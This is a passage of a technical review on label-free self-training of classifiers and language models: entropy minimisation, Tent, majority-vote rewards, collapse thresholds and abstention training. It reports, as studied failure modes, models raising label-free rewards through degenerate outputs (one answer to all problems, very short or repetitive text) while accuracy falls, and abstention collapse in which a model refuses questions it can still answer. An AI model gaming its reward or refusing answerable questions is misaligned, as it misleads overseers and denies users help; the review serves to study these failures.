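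Grandvalet and Bengio tested entropy minimization on two overlapping clouds of points, in 75 setups with different amounts of overlap and data. Its average error rate was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for a classifier trained on the labelled points alone and 10.4% for one that had every label. Unlabelled points helped most when the clouds overlapped least. In another test the true boundary ran through the middle of each cloud, so the assumption was false. The method did almost no harm there, but only because Grandvalet and Bengio chose a λ close to zero after checking each value on held-back labelled points, which would be impossible without labels.

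*An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) points out that large networks can also lower entropy without moving the decision boundary, by producing larger raw scores. Like lowering the softmax temperature, this makes the classifier more confident without changing any prediction.

### Adapting a classifier without labels

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) used entropy minimisation without labelled examples. It started with a classifier trained on clean images and gave it images with noise, blur or other damage. For each batch, Tent recomputes the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its internal features. It then takes one step to lower the average entropy of its predictions on the batch, changing only the scale and shift of each feature, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. For a single image, the easiest way to lower entropy would be to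 put all the probability on the current top class. To discourage this, Tent optimises shared parameters over the whole batch.

On ImageNet-C, a collection of damaged photographs in 1,000 classes, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for the normalisation step alone. But the normalisation step often accounts for most of the improvement. On the most heavily damaged version of CIFAR-10, it cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and entropy minimisation then lowered it to 14.3%.

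In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) found the same pattern across 75 combinations of damage type and severity. Normalisation alone raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points on average, and Tent raised it by 13.3. Tent lowered accuracy in a few conditions, mostly with mild damage, where the original classifier was already right at least 90% of the time. They saw no collapse over 256 continuous batches, which is a short run.

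Tent can also fail from the start. When Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a classifier from handwritten digits to house numbers, the error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. In the opposite direction, the error rate fell from 18.2% to 10.0%.

#### Learning from images the classifier gets wrong

The original argument for Tent was that confident predictions are more often right, so extra confidence should mostly reinforce correct predictions. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing every image that the classifier initially got right, 45% of the set, before adapting it to noisy photographs. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. When they removed every image whose true class was among the classifier's top ten guesses, the gain was still 7.9 points. The normalisation step may account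 for part of these gains, since it doesn't depend on the predictions.

To explain the result, Press and colleagues tracked the images' embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent them, over 50,000 steps. The embeddings formed tighter clusters in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. At first the clusters stayed close to the average positions of the corresponding classes in the original training images, so tighter clusters made the noisy images easier to classify. Later the clusters drifted away from those positions, and accuracy fell. Larger drift in this phase went with larger losses of accuracy, with a correlation of −0.79.

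This suggests that an image with the wrong label can still help the network adjust to noise and so classify other images better. But the link between a cluster and its class comes from the earlier training with labels, not from the entropy objective, and continued training without labels can weaken it.

### Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

The closest equivalent for language models is the majority-vote reward. The model samples several answers to a question, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label. Each sample gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded samples more likely. The vote is then repeated with samples from the updated model.

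He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what this does to a single question. Let p be the current probability of the majority answer and q its probability after the update. The expected reward is simply q. Training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the current model, so the quantity to maximise is

q − β [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

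The bracket is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = exp(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

The best update therefore multiplies the odds on the majority answer by a constant, which is 2 if β is about 1.44. The other answers become less likely but keep their proportions to one another. For example, the majority answer might start with a probability of 0.60 and a second answer with 0.30.

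| Round | Odds on majority answer | Majority answer | Second answer | Chance that ten samples all give the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 6% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 21% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 45% |

If the majority answer is right, accuracy on this question rises from 60% to 92%. If the second answer is right, accuracy falls from 30% to 6%. Sharpening can also turn an uncertain error into a self-consistent one. As the last column shows, a wrong answer that almost always varied between samples at the start is unanimous nearly half the time after three rounds, and semantic entropy cannot flag it when all the samples agree.

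He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability, repeated rounds drive that probability towards 1. This also requires that the updates not shrink too quickly, since a probability that rises every round could otherwise level off below 1. If each round reached its optimum, the probability left for other answers would shrink by a factor of about exp(1/β) per round. Real training is slower because each round takes only one gradient step towards that optimum.

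The effect compounds because the penalty is measured against the latest model. If it were always measured against the original model and the vote didn't change, the optimum in this example would stay at 0.75.

#### When two answers are close

The assumption of a stable majority fails when two answers have similar probabilities. With a 60–40 split and three samples, the less likely answer wins the vote 35% of the time. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that such chance results early in training can determine the model's final answer. Once one answer has a clear lead, the reward widens it.

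They trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on ten-option exam questions, usually one question at a time, until one option reached a probability of 0.95. In the sets of questions that they kept training on for 300 steps, the models did not change their answers to any of the 1,792 decided questions afterwards.

Hwang and colleagues could also forecast the winner before training, using the starting probabilities and a measurement of how the shared parameters link the options. Their forecasts beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Training lowers the scores of unpopular options, which also lowers the score of an option that depends on the same parameters. This can let the initial runner-up win. Questions can also affect one another. In sets of 64 questions trained together, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with a predicted 83% without shared parameters.

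Sharpening usually favours the model's first preference, but not always. On 113 of the 500 questions, the smallest Qwen model's first choice was wrong and its second was right. Training could correct some of these errors, but it could equally replace a correct first choice with an incorrect second choice, because neither the sampling noise nor the links between options depend on which answer is true.

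### Rise and fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training with the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples, but training eventually failed under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

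The same rise and fall occurred with four other rewards that need no labels, although the failures looked different.

| Reward | What it favours | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
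| Token-level entropy | Certain next-token predictions | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high mean log-probability | Repetitive text |

The probability reward favours short answers because it doesn't average over tokens. Averaging removes that bias but rewards repetition, since a model can predict repeated text with great confidence.

A useful confidence signal isn't necessarily safe to optimise. The last reward is the same number that Asaria and colleagues used as a frozen signal. Once it becomes a reward, the model can raise it by changing how it writes, much as An and Xu's model could by changing its answers.

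The starting model also affects how long the gains last. With the majority-vote reward, base Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and base Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. In both cases the reward had stopped agreeing with the true answers. A Qwen model that had already learned to reason from worked examples kept its reward more than 80% accurate throughout. This run shows that some models can avoid collapse for at least as long as the experiment lasted, although He and colleagues call collapse inevitable.

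They propose using the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from training with true answers. Across seven models, those whose reward accuracy dropped later gained more. They call this measure label-free, but reward accuracy as they define it compares the reward with the true one, which requires reference answers.

#### Training on one problem

To find out whether the early gains came from correcting errors, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 maths problems, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 runs, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

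The exceptions are possible because a model builds its standard answer by taking the most probable token each time, and the result isn't always the complete answer with the highest reward. In the two runs that corrected an error, the sample with the highest reward was usually right even while the standard answer was wrong. Sharpening then moved the model towards an answer that already had a high reward. In the run that went the other way, the sample with the highest reward alternated between right and wrong.

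### How can wrong answers improve other answers?

He and colleagues next trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. They tested each resulting model on two problems it hadn't trained on, and each went from wrong to right on both. However, these were the same two problems that had gone from wrong to right in the single-problem runs. The model already tended to give correct solutions the highest scores on both, so any general sharpening might have been enough to correct its answers.

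A broader test used 32 training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of 64 samples. After 100 training steps, the most common answer was still wrong on all 32, yet accuracy rose on two sets of competition problems. An average benchmark score can therefore improve even when training has entrenched a wrong answer to every question in the training set.

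Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation based on how a batch of problems changes shared parameters. Each problem contributes a gradient, the direction in which its reward would move the parameters, and training adds these gradients together. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest.

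The effect of wrong votes then depends on whether the errors they add to the gradient point in the same direction. If they don't, quadrupling a large batch only doubles the sum of the errors, while the sum of the useful gradients roughly quadruples because they share a direction. Wilson and colleagues measured this on five models by computing the gradients that majority votes and true answers would produce from the same samples. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority-vote update from one half of the problems had a similarity of 0.60 with the true-answer update from the other half, on a scale where identical directions score 1, compared with 0.61 when both updates used true answers.

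The first batch for that model included 76 problems with a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. When they flipped up to 30% of the true labels at random, the update kept its direction, but flipping the same share by a single rule based on response length destroyed that direction.

This is consistent with the experiment with 32 wrong majorities, where every batch contained all 32 problems, so the same wrong votes could push the model in the same directions step after step. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when training revisits the same problems. They also expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions, which produce related errors. Even in their maths runs, training with true answers eventually gave better majority answers on new problems.

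These results probably apply less well to factual recall, because factual questions don't share methods the way maths problems do. Gradients from other questions might dilute the effect of a wrong vote, but they have no obvious way to teach the model the right answer, such as a date.

### Why many problems collapse together

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, always training for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated some of these sizes three times, and the results held. With 32 problems, the model saw each one 600 times, while with 16,384 it saw each only about once, so repeating individual problems can't explain the collapse. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. They found that the model's outputs moved about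 twice as far from those of the original model with 512 problems as with 32.

In the most extreme form of collapse, the model gives the same answer to every problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to all maths problems. Every sample then agrees with the majority, so the model earns the full reward. The theorem about a single question doesn't explain this, because it describes how training sharpens the model's answers to each question towards the one it initially preferred for that question.

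Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the problems collapse together because they share a direction in the parameters. Some parameter changes affect only one problem, while others shift all the answers the same way, for example by making one number more likely everywhere. Each problem receives only a small share of the training, but a shared direction accumulates the training signal from all of them.

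Ding's simplest model has N problems with two possible answers each. The log-odds for problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared, and λ is the strength of the shared direction. With three samples per vote, training pushes the log-odds on average by

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of the first answer. The push is zero at p = 0.5 and otherwise favours the answer that is already ahead. With a step size of η, the average change per update is

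change in zᵢ = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

The first term is ordinary sharpening, which slows down as N grows because each problem comes up less often in training. The second is the shared push, whose strength doesn't depend on N.

Suppose half the problems lean towards the first answer with log-odds of 0.5 and half lean equally towards the second. Their pushes cancel, so the shared term is zero. If chance then moves every problem by 0.1 towards the first answer, the log-odds become 0.6 and −0.4, and the pushes become 0.067 and −0.047. These no longer cancel, and the remainder moves all the problems further towards the first answer.

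For confident problems the opposite happens. If the log-odds start at 2 and −2, the same shift produces pushes of 0.076 and −0.084, which together move the log-odds back. The effect reverses at log-odds of 1.32, where the preferred answer has a probability of 0.79.

The outcome therefore depends on a race. Ordinary sharpening makes each problem confident enough to resist the shared push, while the shared push grows for as long as enough problems are undecided. A larger training set slows the sharpening and gives the shared push more time. Collapse becomes likely when the number of problems exceeds

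critical N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[Fₘₐₓ/F(a)])

Here δ is the initial size of the shared push, which comes from sampling noise, and a is the initial log-odds of each problem's preferred answer. Fₘₐₓ is the maximum of F, about 0.096. The critical number is the growth the shared push needs to overturn answers, divided by the growth each extra problem allows. It is lower when the shared direction is strong and when the model starts unsure.

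In simulations, the growth needed (the numerator) was about 2.64. With λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62 for the preferred answer, F(a) is 0.058 and the second logarithm is 0.514. The formula then gives 2.64/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 514 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536. Ding fitted the 2.64 to the simulations, so this match is less informative than how the threshold changes with the starting probability and λ. At a starting probability of 0.75, the threshold rose to 8,740. Above 0.79, no simulation collapsed at any size tested. Doubling λ should divide the threshold by four, and in the simulations it fell by slightly more than that.

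The 536 is close to He and colleagues' threshold, which is between 128 and 512. This similarity isn't evidence for the theory, because Ding chose λ freely and nobody has measured it in He and colleagues' model. The theory better matches their finding that base models, which started out less certain, collapsed sooner than the fine-tuned versions.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) similarly concludes, from a separate analysis, that final-answer rewards and shared parameters together push majority-vote training towards one answer for all inputs.

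#### A test in a small Transformer

Ding tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network read six digits and had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. It first learned from labels until it was right 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the version. It then trained on its own majority votes.

One version of the network had no shared direction. It processed each input twice, once with the two halves swapped, and subtracted the second result from the first. This cancelled any change that moved all the outputs equally. None of its 168 runs collapsed, even when the starting model was very uncertain. Ding then added a bias that moved all the answers together. When this bias was strong, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes collapse in this network, because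 the bias left the other links between problems almost unchanged.

The ordinary network, which has a shared direction by default, also collapsed more often when trained on more problems. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. In a typical collapse, accuracy on new inputs fell from 82% to 50%, the same as guessing, while the reward reached its maximum.

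The theory was much less successful at predicting individual cases. Ding measured the links between problems before training and used them to forecast which settings would mostly collapse. The forecasts were right 71% of the time, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse. They ranked the runs by risk quite well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but underestimated the risk. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though its starting confidence should have made it safe. This is partly because the formula treats the links as fixed, when training changes them.

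Ding did not test a pretrained language model, which has many shared directions and far more than two possible answers. Factual questions may offer some protection, since a name or date that is plausible for one question is usually implausible for the next, but "I don't know" can answer any of them.

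## Does abstention training harden confident errors or only leave them in place?

Abstention training can leave a confident error unchanged or make the model more confident in it. Suppose a model names the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal in nine of ten samples before training and in all ten afterwards. Users get the same wrong answer, but the error has hardened. Semantic entropy can no longer be used to detect it, because the value is now the same as for a unanimous correct answer.

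Abstention training makes each answer it keeps as a target more probable, whether the answer is right or wrong, but the probability barely changes if the model was already nearly certain. Training on "I don't know" targets changes the model much more and has more effect on its answers to other questions. It can therefore suppress confident errors too, usually along with many right answers.

### Kept answers

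As with the hard pseudo-labels described earlier, a training step raises the target's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the target's current probability, and lowers every other answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the first is the target, their scores change in proportion to +0.30, −0.20 and −0.10. For longer answers, this happens at each token.

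Now suppose the target is a random sample from the model. The first answer is the target 70% of the time and gets a push of +0.30. The other 30% of the time it gets −0.70. The average push is 0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.70 = 0, and it is also zero for the other two answers. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, use this result to argue that self-training does not have to make a model more certain. The result applies only to the average push at the model's current weights, but any single sample still moves the model.

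For abstention training, Asaria and colleagues use the model's greedy answer, made up of its most probable tokens, as the target instead of a random sample. The target in Tjandra and colleagues' recipe is nearly always the greedy answer too. When the leading answer is the target every time, its push is always 1 − p, which is positive, and no other samples offset it.

The push shrinks as the model approaches certainty about the answer. The table shows a kept answer over ten training steps, with a step size of 1, in a simplified model whose only adjustable number for each question is the log-odds of the kept answer.

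| Probability before | First push | Probability after ten steps | Chance that ten samples all agree, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 3% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 35% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.991 | 90% | 91% |

When a model gives a wrong answer with 0.99 confidence, training leaves the error in place because the confidence can hardly rise. A wrong answer at 0.70 changes far more. The errors most susceptible to hardening are those where the model was just confident enough for the training recipe to keep its answer.

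The threshold therefore affects how much hardening is possible. A semantic entropy threshold of 0.5 keeps an answer only if at least nine of ten samples agree. An answer with a probability of 0.70 passes that test about 15% of the time, and one at 0.90 about 74% of the time. A threshold above 0.61 also keeps 7–3 splits, and so many more errors whose probability can still rise.

In the invented set of 1,000 questions, the model made 130 confident errors, and on 90 of these all ten samples agreed. If training makes the other 40 unanimous too, there are still 130 confident errors at the original threshold, but self-consistent errors rise from 90 to 130. Before training, a developer could have removed those 40 by tightening the threshold. Afterwards, no threshold on newly computed semantic entropy can remove them. The 100 right answers that were nearly unanimous also become unanimous, so a developer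 can learn less from agreement than before.

Training partly just makes the model's wording more consistent. If a model splits its probability between "1912" and "in 1912", training on the first makes the second less likely without changing the date. When every sample already has the same meaning, training can't make the model give that meaning more often.

### "I don't know" targets

Before training, a model that answers nearly everything gives "I don't know" a very low probability. If that probability is 0.01, the push towards it is 0.99, or 99 times the push on a kept answer with probability 0.99. Suppose the 650 kept answers in the invented set have an average probability of 0.95. Their initial pushes add up to about 33, while those on the 350 abstention targets add up to about 347, so most of the signal early in training concerns when to abstain.

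The same step lowers the other answers in proportion to their probabilities. If the right answer has a probability of 0.50 and two wrong ones have 0.30 and 0.19, the step lowers the right answer the most. In the invented set, the model was unsure but right on 100 questions, and training on the targets teaches it to withhold all 100 answers.

Some targets may also go out of date during training. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that, in abstention training based on correctness labels, fine-tuning can improve a model's answer to a question whose target is still "I don't know". They tested this by fine-tuning models on questions the models already answered correctly and confidently, then looking at questions with a correctness score below 0.5. On MMLU, the score rose on 63% to 69% of those questions.

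This evidence is weaker than it looks. The MMLU score was the probability of the right option, and any random change would raise that on about half the questions. The TriviaQA score was the share of right answers among ten samples, and it rose on only 12% to 23% of questions. Stale targets probably account for some, but not most, of the lost answers on open questions.

### How the effects spread to other questions

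Questions share parameters, so a training step on one also changes the model's answers to others. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* analyses this effect, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with excessive refusals, applies the analysis to the first token of a reply. Reduced to one score per question, the formula is

change at question B ≈ step size × similarity of A and B × push at question A

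Training on one question affects another more when the two are similar, meaning that parameter changes that raise the score on one also raise it on the other. The effect is also proportional to how strongly training pushes the score on the first question. Keeping a wrong answer that already has a probability of 0.99 as the target therefore has little effect on other questions, while a new "I don't know" target has nearly a hundred times as much at the same similarity.

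Errors that training leaves in place might still spread to other answers. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* suggests that a fine-tuned model may use facts from its answer to one question when it answers another, so a wrong date it learned to repeat could turn up elsewhere. However, the paper proposes this to explain hallucinations after fine-tuning in general, and its test did not involve abstention.

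A wrong answer's own training target can push the model to keep it while the targets for other questions push the model to abstain. For example, a wrong answer in the training set might have a probability of 0.99, and five uncertain questions might each have a similarity of 0.1 to it. Their targets push the model to abstain on it with a combined strength of about 0.5, while its own target pushes the other way with a strength of only 0.01. If the wrong answer's probability falls to 0.5, the push from its own target grows to 0.5. The pushes from the other questions also fade as the model learns to abstain on them. With enough training, the model should go back to giving the wrong answer.

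Nearly all the questions that users ask are new, so the model has no training target for them that would restore its original answer. What happens to confident errors in use therefore depends on which trained responses generalize to new questions, and "I don't know" generalizes more strongly than any answer that training preserves.

#### What abstention spreads to

A model trained to abstain on unfamiliar questions mostly extends this to new questions that are unfamiliar in the same way. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compared two models trained on the same number of "I don't know" targets. The model whose targets were on unfamiliar questions abstained more as new questions became less familiar, while familiarity had no effect on how often the model whose targets were on random questions abstained.

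Confident errors about famous subjects are therefore harder to reach with abstention training, and Cheang and colleagues found a possible further reason in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B. By layer 25, the states for errors with only a weak link to the subject had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to one another, compared with about 0.2 among right answers and among errors that rested on a strong association. Because the states for weakly linked errors are more alike, a model can more easily learn one response for all of those errors.

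The boundary between questions to answer and questions to abstain on is often poor, even with correctness labels. Zhu and colleagues found that many questions with an abstention target had hidden states very similar to those of questions with an answer target. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, with four abstentions for every answer, and tested it on new questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

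| Test set | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after | Error rate among answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.8% → 45.4% | 33.2% → 13.2% | 33% → 23% |
| Natural Questions | 40.3% → 17.2% | 59.7% → 25.6% | 60% → 60% |

On TriviaQA, the model withheld a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. On Natural Questions, it abstained on 57% of questions without lowering the error rate among the questions it answered, so it did no better than abstaining at random.

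Sorting questions by a confidence signal might separate those to answer from those to decline more cleanly. Zhu and colleagues argue that certainty changes gradually between similar questions, while correctness can jump. When they selected training questions using both certainty and correctness, fewer similar questions had conflicting targets. But this selection also favoured confident right answers and uncertain wrong ones, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out the questions in between.

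*DeclineCraft* (2026) found the same problem when models could use retrieved documents as well as their own knowledge. Fine-tuning for abstention cut a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on answerable questions from 49.1% to 22.7%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 57.9% to 24.5%. The smaller model abstained on 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. That is not far below its overall 49.1%, so its abstentions were only weakly related to difficulty. The models had learned to abstain on other tasks, so these results measure how well the methods transfer to a new task, not how well they work on the tasks they were designed for.

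### One round or many

Both recipes use a frozen signal, so training cannot add new errors to the targets, but it may make the model more confident in the 130 errors in the invented set.

A developer might instead repeat the procedure, using the trained model to generate new answers, recomputing the signal and building new targets. If the developer scores abstentions like any other answer, ten replies of "I don't know" have zero semantic entropy because they all mean the same thing. They look as confident as a unanimous answer, so the procedure keeps them. The table shows what happens with a threshold of 0.5 when the model sometimes answers "Canberra" and sometimes abstains.

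| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Next target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 "Canberra" | 0 | "Canberra" |
| 9 "Canberra", 1 "I don't know" | 0.33 | "Canberra" |
| 6 "Canberra", 4 "I don't know" | 0.67 | "I don't know" |
| 3 "Canberra", 7 "I don't know" | 0.61 | "I don't know" |
| 10 "I don't know" | 0 | "I don't know" |

The rule turns any mixture of responses that is uncertain enough to cross the threshold into an abstention, even if most samples gave the right answer. Once the model abstains on a question every time, the next round trains it to keep abstaining. Training reinforces a unanimous wrong answer in the same way. Over several rounds, the mixed responses should disappear, leaving consistent answers and consistent abstentions that score as equally certain on the signal.

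Log-probability has the same weakness. A model that has learned to write "I'm not sure" gives each of those tokens a probability close to 1, so the phrase ranks among its most confident outputs. Suppose the recipe turns the least confident 30% of outputs into abstentions in every round. After the first round, the model abstains on 300 of 1,000 questions. Those abstentions move to the top of the ranking, so the next 300 must come from the 700 questions it still answers. If training works perfectly, coverage falls from 70% to 40%, then 10%, then zero.

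These outcomes follow from the rules, not from experiments. Real training would match them less exactly, because a model does not learn every target and training on one question affects the answers to others.

#### Would random samples avoid lock-in?

Using random samples instead of greedy answers removes the systematic push towards the leading answer, but repeated rounds can still lock in an answer by chance. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple model that stores a separate set of probabilities for each context. In each round, the model draws n samples from these probabilities, then replaces the probabilities with the sample proportions.

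Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.70 and the right one 0.30, and each round resets these probabilities to the answers' shares of ten samples. One draw might give eight wrong and two right, so the next round starts at 0.80 and 0.20. Another might give six wrong and four right. The average over all possible draws remains 0.70 and 0.30, but once all ten samples agree, the other answer has a probability of zero and can't be sampled again.

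Seddik and colleagues prove that one answer eventually locks in, and that each answer's chance of winning equals its starting probability. The wrong answer in this example therefore locks in 70% of the time. By their bounds, lock-in takes between about 9 and 39 rounds on average. With greedy targets instead of random samples, the wrong answer would win every time, as it would under the sharpening that He and colleagues proved for a stable majority vote.

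*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a more general argument, in which each outcome's probability stays the same on average but the process still ends with a single outcome. Neither analysis includes parameters shared between questions, which could speed up or slow lock-in.

### Abstention collapse

Reinforcement learning provides the clearest example of abstention taking over. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This reward requires labels showing which answers are right, but the work is still relevant to label-free training, where pressure to abstain on hard questions can also spread to questions the model can answer.

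If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward for giving it is (1 + λ)q − λ. With a penalty of λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when q is above 0.82. An answer with q = 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.45, while one with q = 0.2 has an expected reward of −3.4.

Let p be the probability that the model answers and v its log-odds. The average push on v from the reward is

p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ]

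If each question had its own v, the model would learn to answer the first question and abstain on the second. But if half the questions are like the first, half are like the second, and all share one v, the average expected reward for answering is −1.475, and training lowers v for every question. The shared parameter plays much the same role as the shared direction in Ding's account of majority-vote collapse.

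Once p is close to zero, the factor p(1 − p) makes the reward's push on p very weak, even on questions where answering would earn points. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model pulls p back up, but Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor, so it weakens too. They identify three conditions for collapse: answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a bounded confidence readout, and abstaining is one of the actions that training rewards. Within the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents collapse.

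Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, mixed so that answering every question would lose points. The model's first token had to mark whether it would answer or refuse. On 500 held-out questions that it could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had learned to refuse questions it could still answer.

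Che and colleagues used a control experiment to trace the collapse to the hard questions. When they removed only the reward signal from those questions, the median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. The training curve would not have shown the failure, because average reward rises towards zero as the model stops giving answers that lose points.

In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version recovered from the collapse. Its probability of answering fell within ten steps, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more, and rose again before step 7,900. At the end, the median probability was 1.0 and the average was 0.65. Che and colleagues also discuss two earlier projects that rewarded abstention without causing runaway refusal. Both used a penalty of only 1, and their training data may not have met the first condition.

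One-round abstention fine-tuning is partly protected against this kind of collapse. If a kept answer's probability falls to 0.001, training on that answer pushes the probability back up with a strength of 0.999, compared with about 0.001 in the reinforcement learning setup. Total collapse on the training questions is therefore unlikely as long as the kept answers remain targets. Repeated rounds can remove this protection, because a new round may replace a kept answer with "I don't know" as the target.

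A label-free reward can also lead to near-total abstention, though for a different reason, as it did in An and Xu's run without the accuracy reward, described earlier.

### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues tested how repeated training on its own answers affects a model's confidence. Their experiment had no abstention targets, so it isolates the effect of training on kept answers. They started with Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning switched off and 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each of the five rounds had three steps.

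1. The current model answered every question once, at a temperature of 1 and with a setting called top-p at 0.95. This setting samples only from the most probable tokens that together have at least 95% of the probability.
2. Sumit and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its 3,000 answers, passing through the data twice.
3. The updated model answered the same questions in the next round.

Each model was tested on 600 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU that were not in the training set. The figures after training are averages over three runs.

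| Measure | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

The changes in accuracy and AUROC are within the noise. But among the 120 questions in the most confident fifth, wrong answers rose from 16 to 24. The error rate in that group varied by about three percentage points between runs. The fall in average precision, which also gives the most weight to confident answers, is better supported, because its 95% interval excluded zero in each of the three runs.

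The model also became more overconfident overall. Its average confidence started at 96%, with an accuracy of 57%, which left little room for a visible increase. Sumit and colleagues therefore fitted a temperature to the original model so that its confidence matched its accuracy, and used the same temperature for the later models. After five rounds, average confidence was 4.9 percentage points above accuracy.

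This is good evidence that self-training can make a small model's most confident answers less reliable, even on questions it did not train on. It doesn't show that particular errors hardened, because the most confident fifth can contain different questions before and after training. Some of the extra errors may be answers that only moved up the confidence ranking.

#### Why the model became more certain

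The average push would have been zero if the model had trained once on exact samples of its own answers. The experiment differed from that setup in two ways.

One was repetition. The first pass moved the model towards the answer it happened to draw, and the second pass moved it further in the same direction instead of using a new sample. The other was top-p sampling, which removes unlikely tokens and, at this setting, always selects the leading token if its probability is at least 0.95. The share of tokens for which this was true rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds, so the sampling became greedier as the model became more certain.

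Sumit and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's next-token predictions on the answers it generated. Entropy fell by 60% over four rounds, or about 20% per round. Switching off top-p sampling reduced the drop to about 14% per round, and training on each answer only once reduced it to about 6%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, although they tried that combination in only one run. When they trained twice on a random half of the answers, which takes the same number of steps as training once on all of them, entropy still fell by 12% per round. So the benefit of training on each answer once doesn't come only from doing less training.

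Abstention recipes remove more randomness than top-p sampling does, because they use greedy answers, which involve no random choices. They also select answers by confidence, which discards many of the dissenting samples that would have offset the push toward greater confidence. In a single run, training on the more confident half of the answers made the model more overconfident than training on a random half. However, one round of abstention training gives any such effect much less time to build up than five rounds of self-training.

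*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports growing overconfidence in models that try to improve themselves, but most of its experiments didn't involve training. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each answered MMLU questions, wrote feedback on their own answers and revised them over several rounds. Calibration error generally rose, and the most confident answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first.

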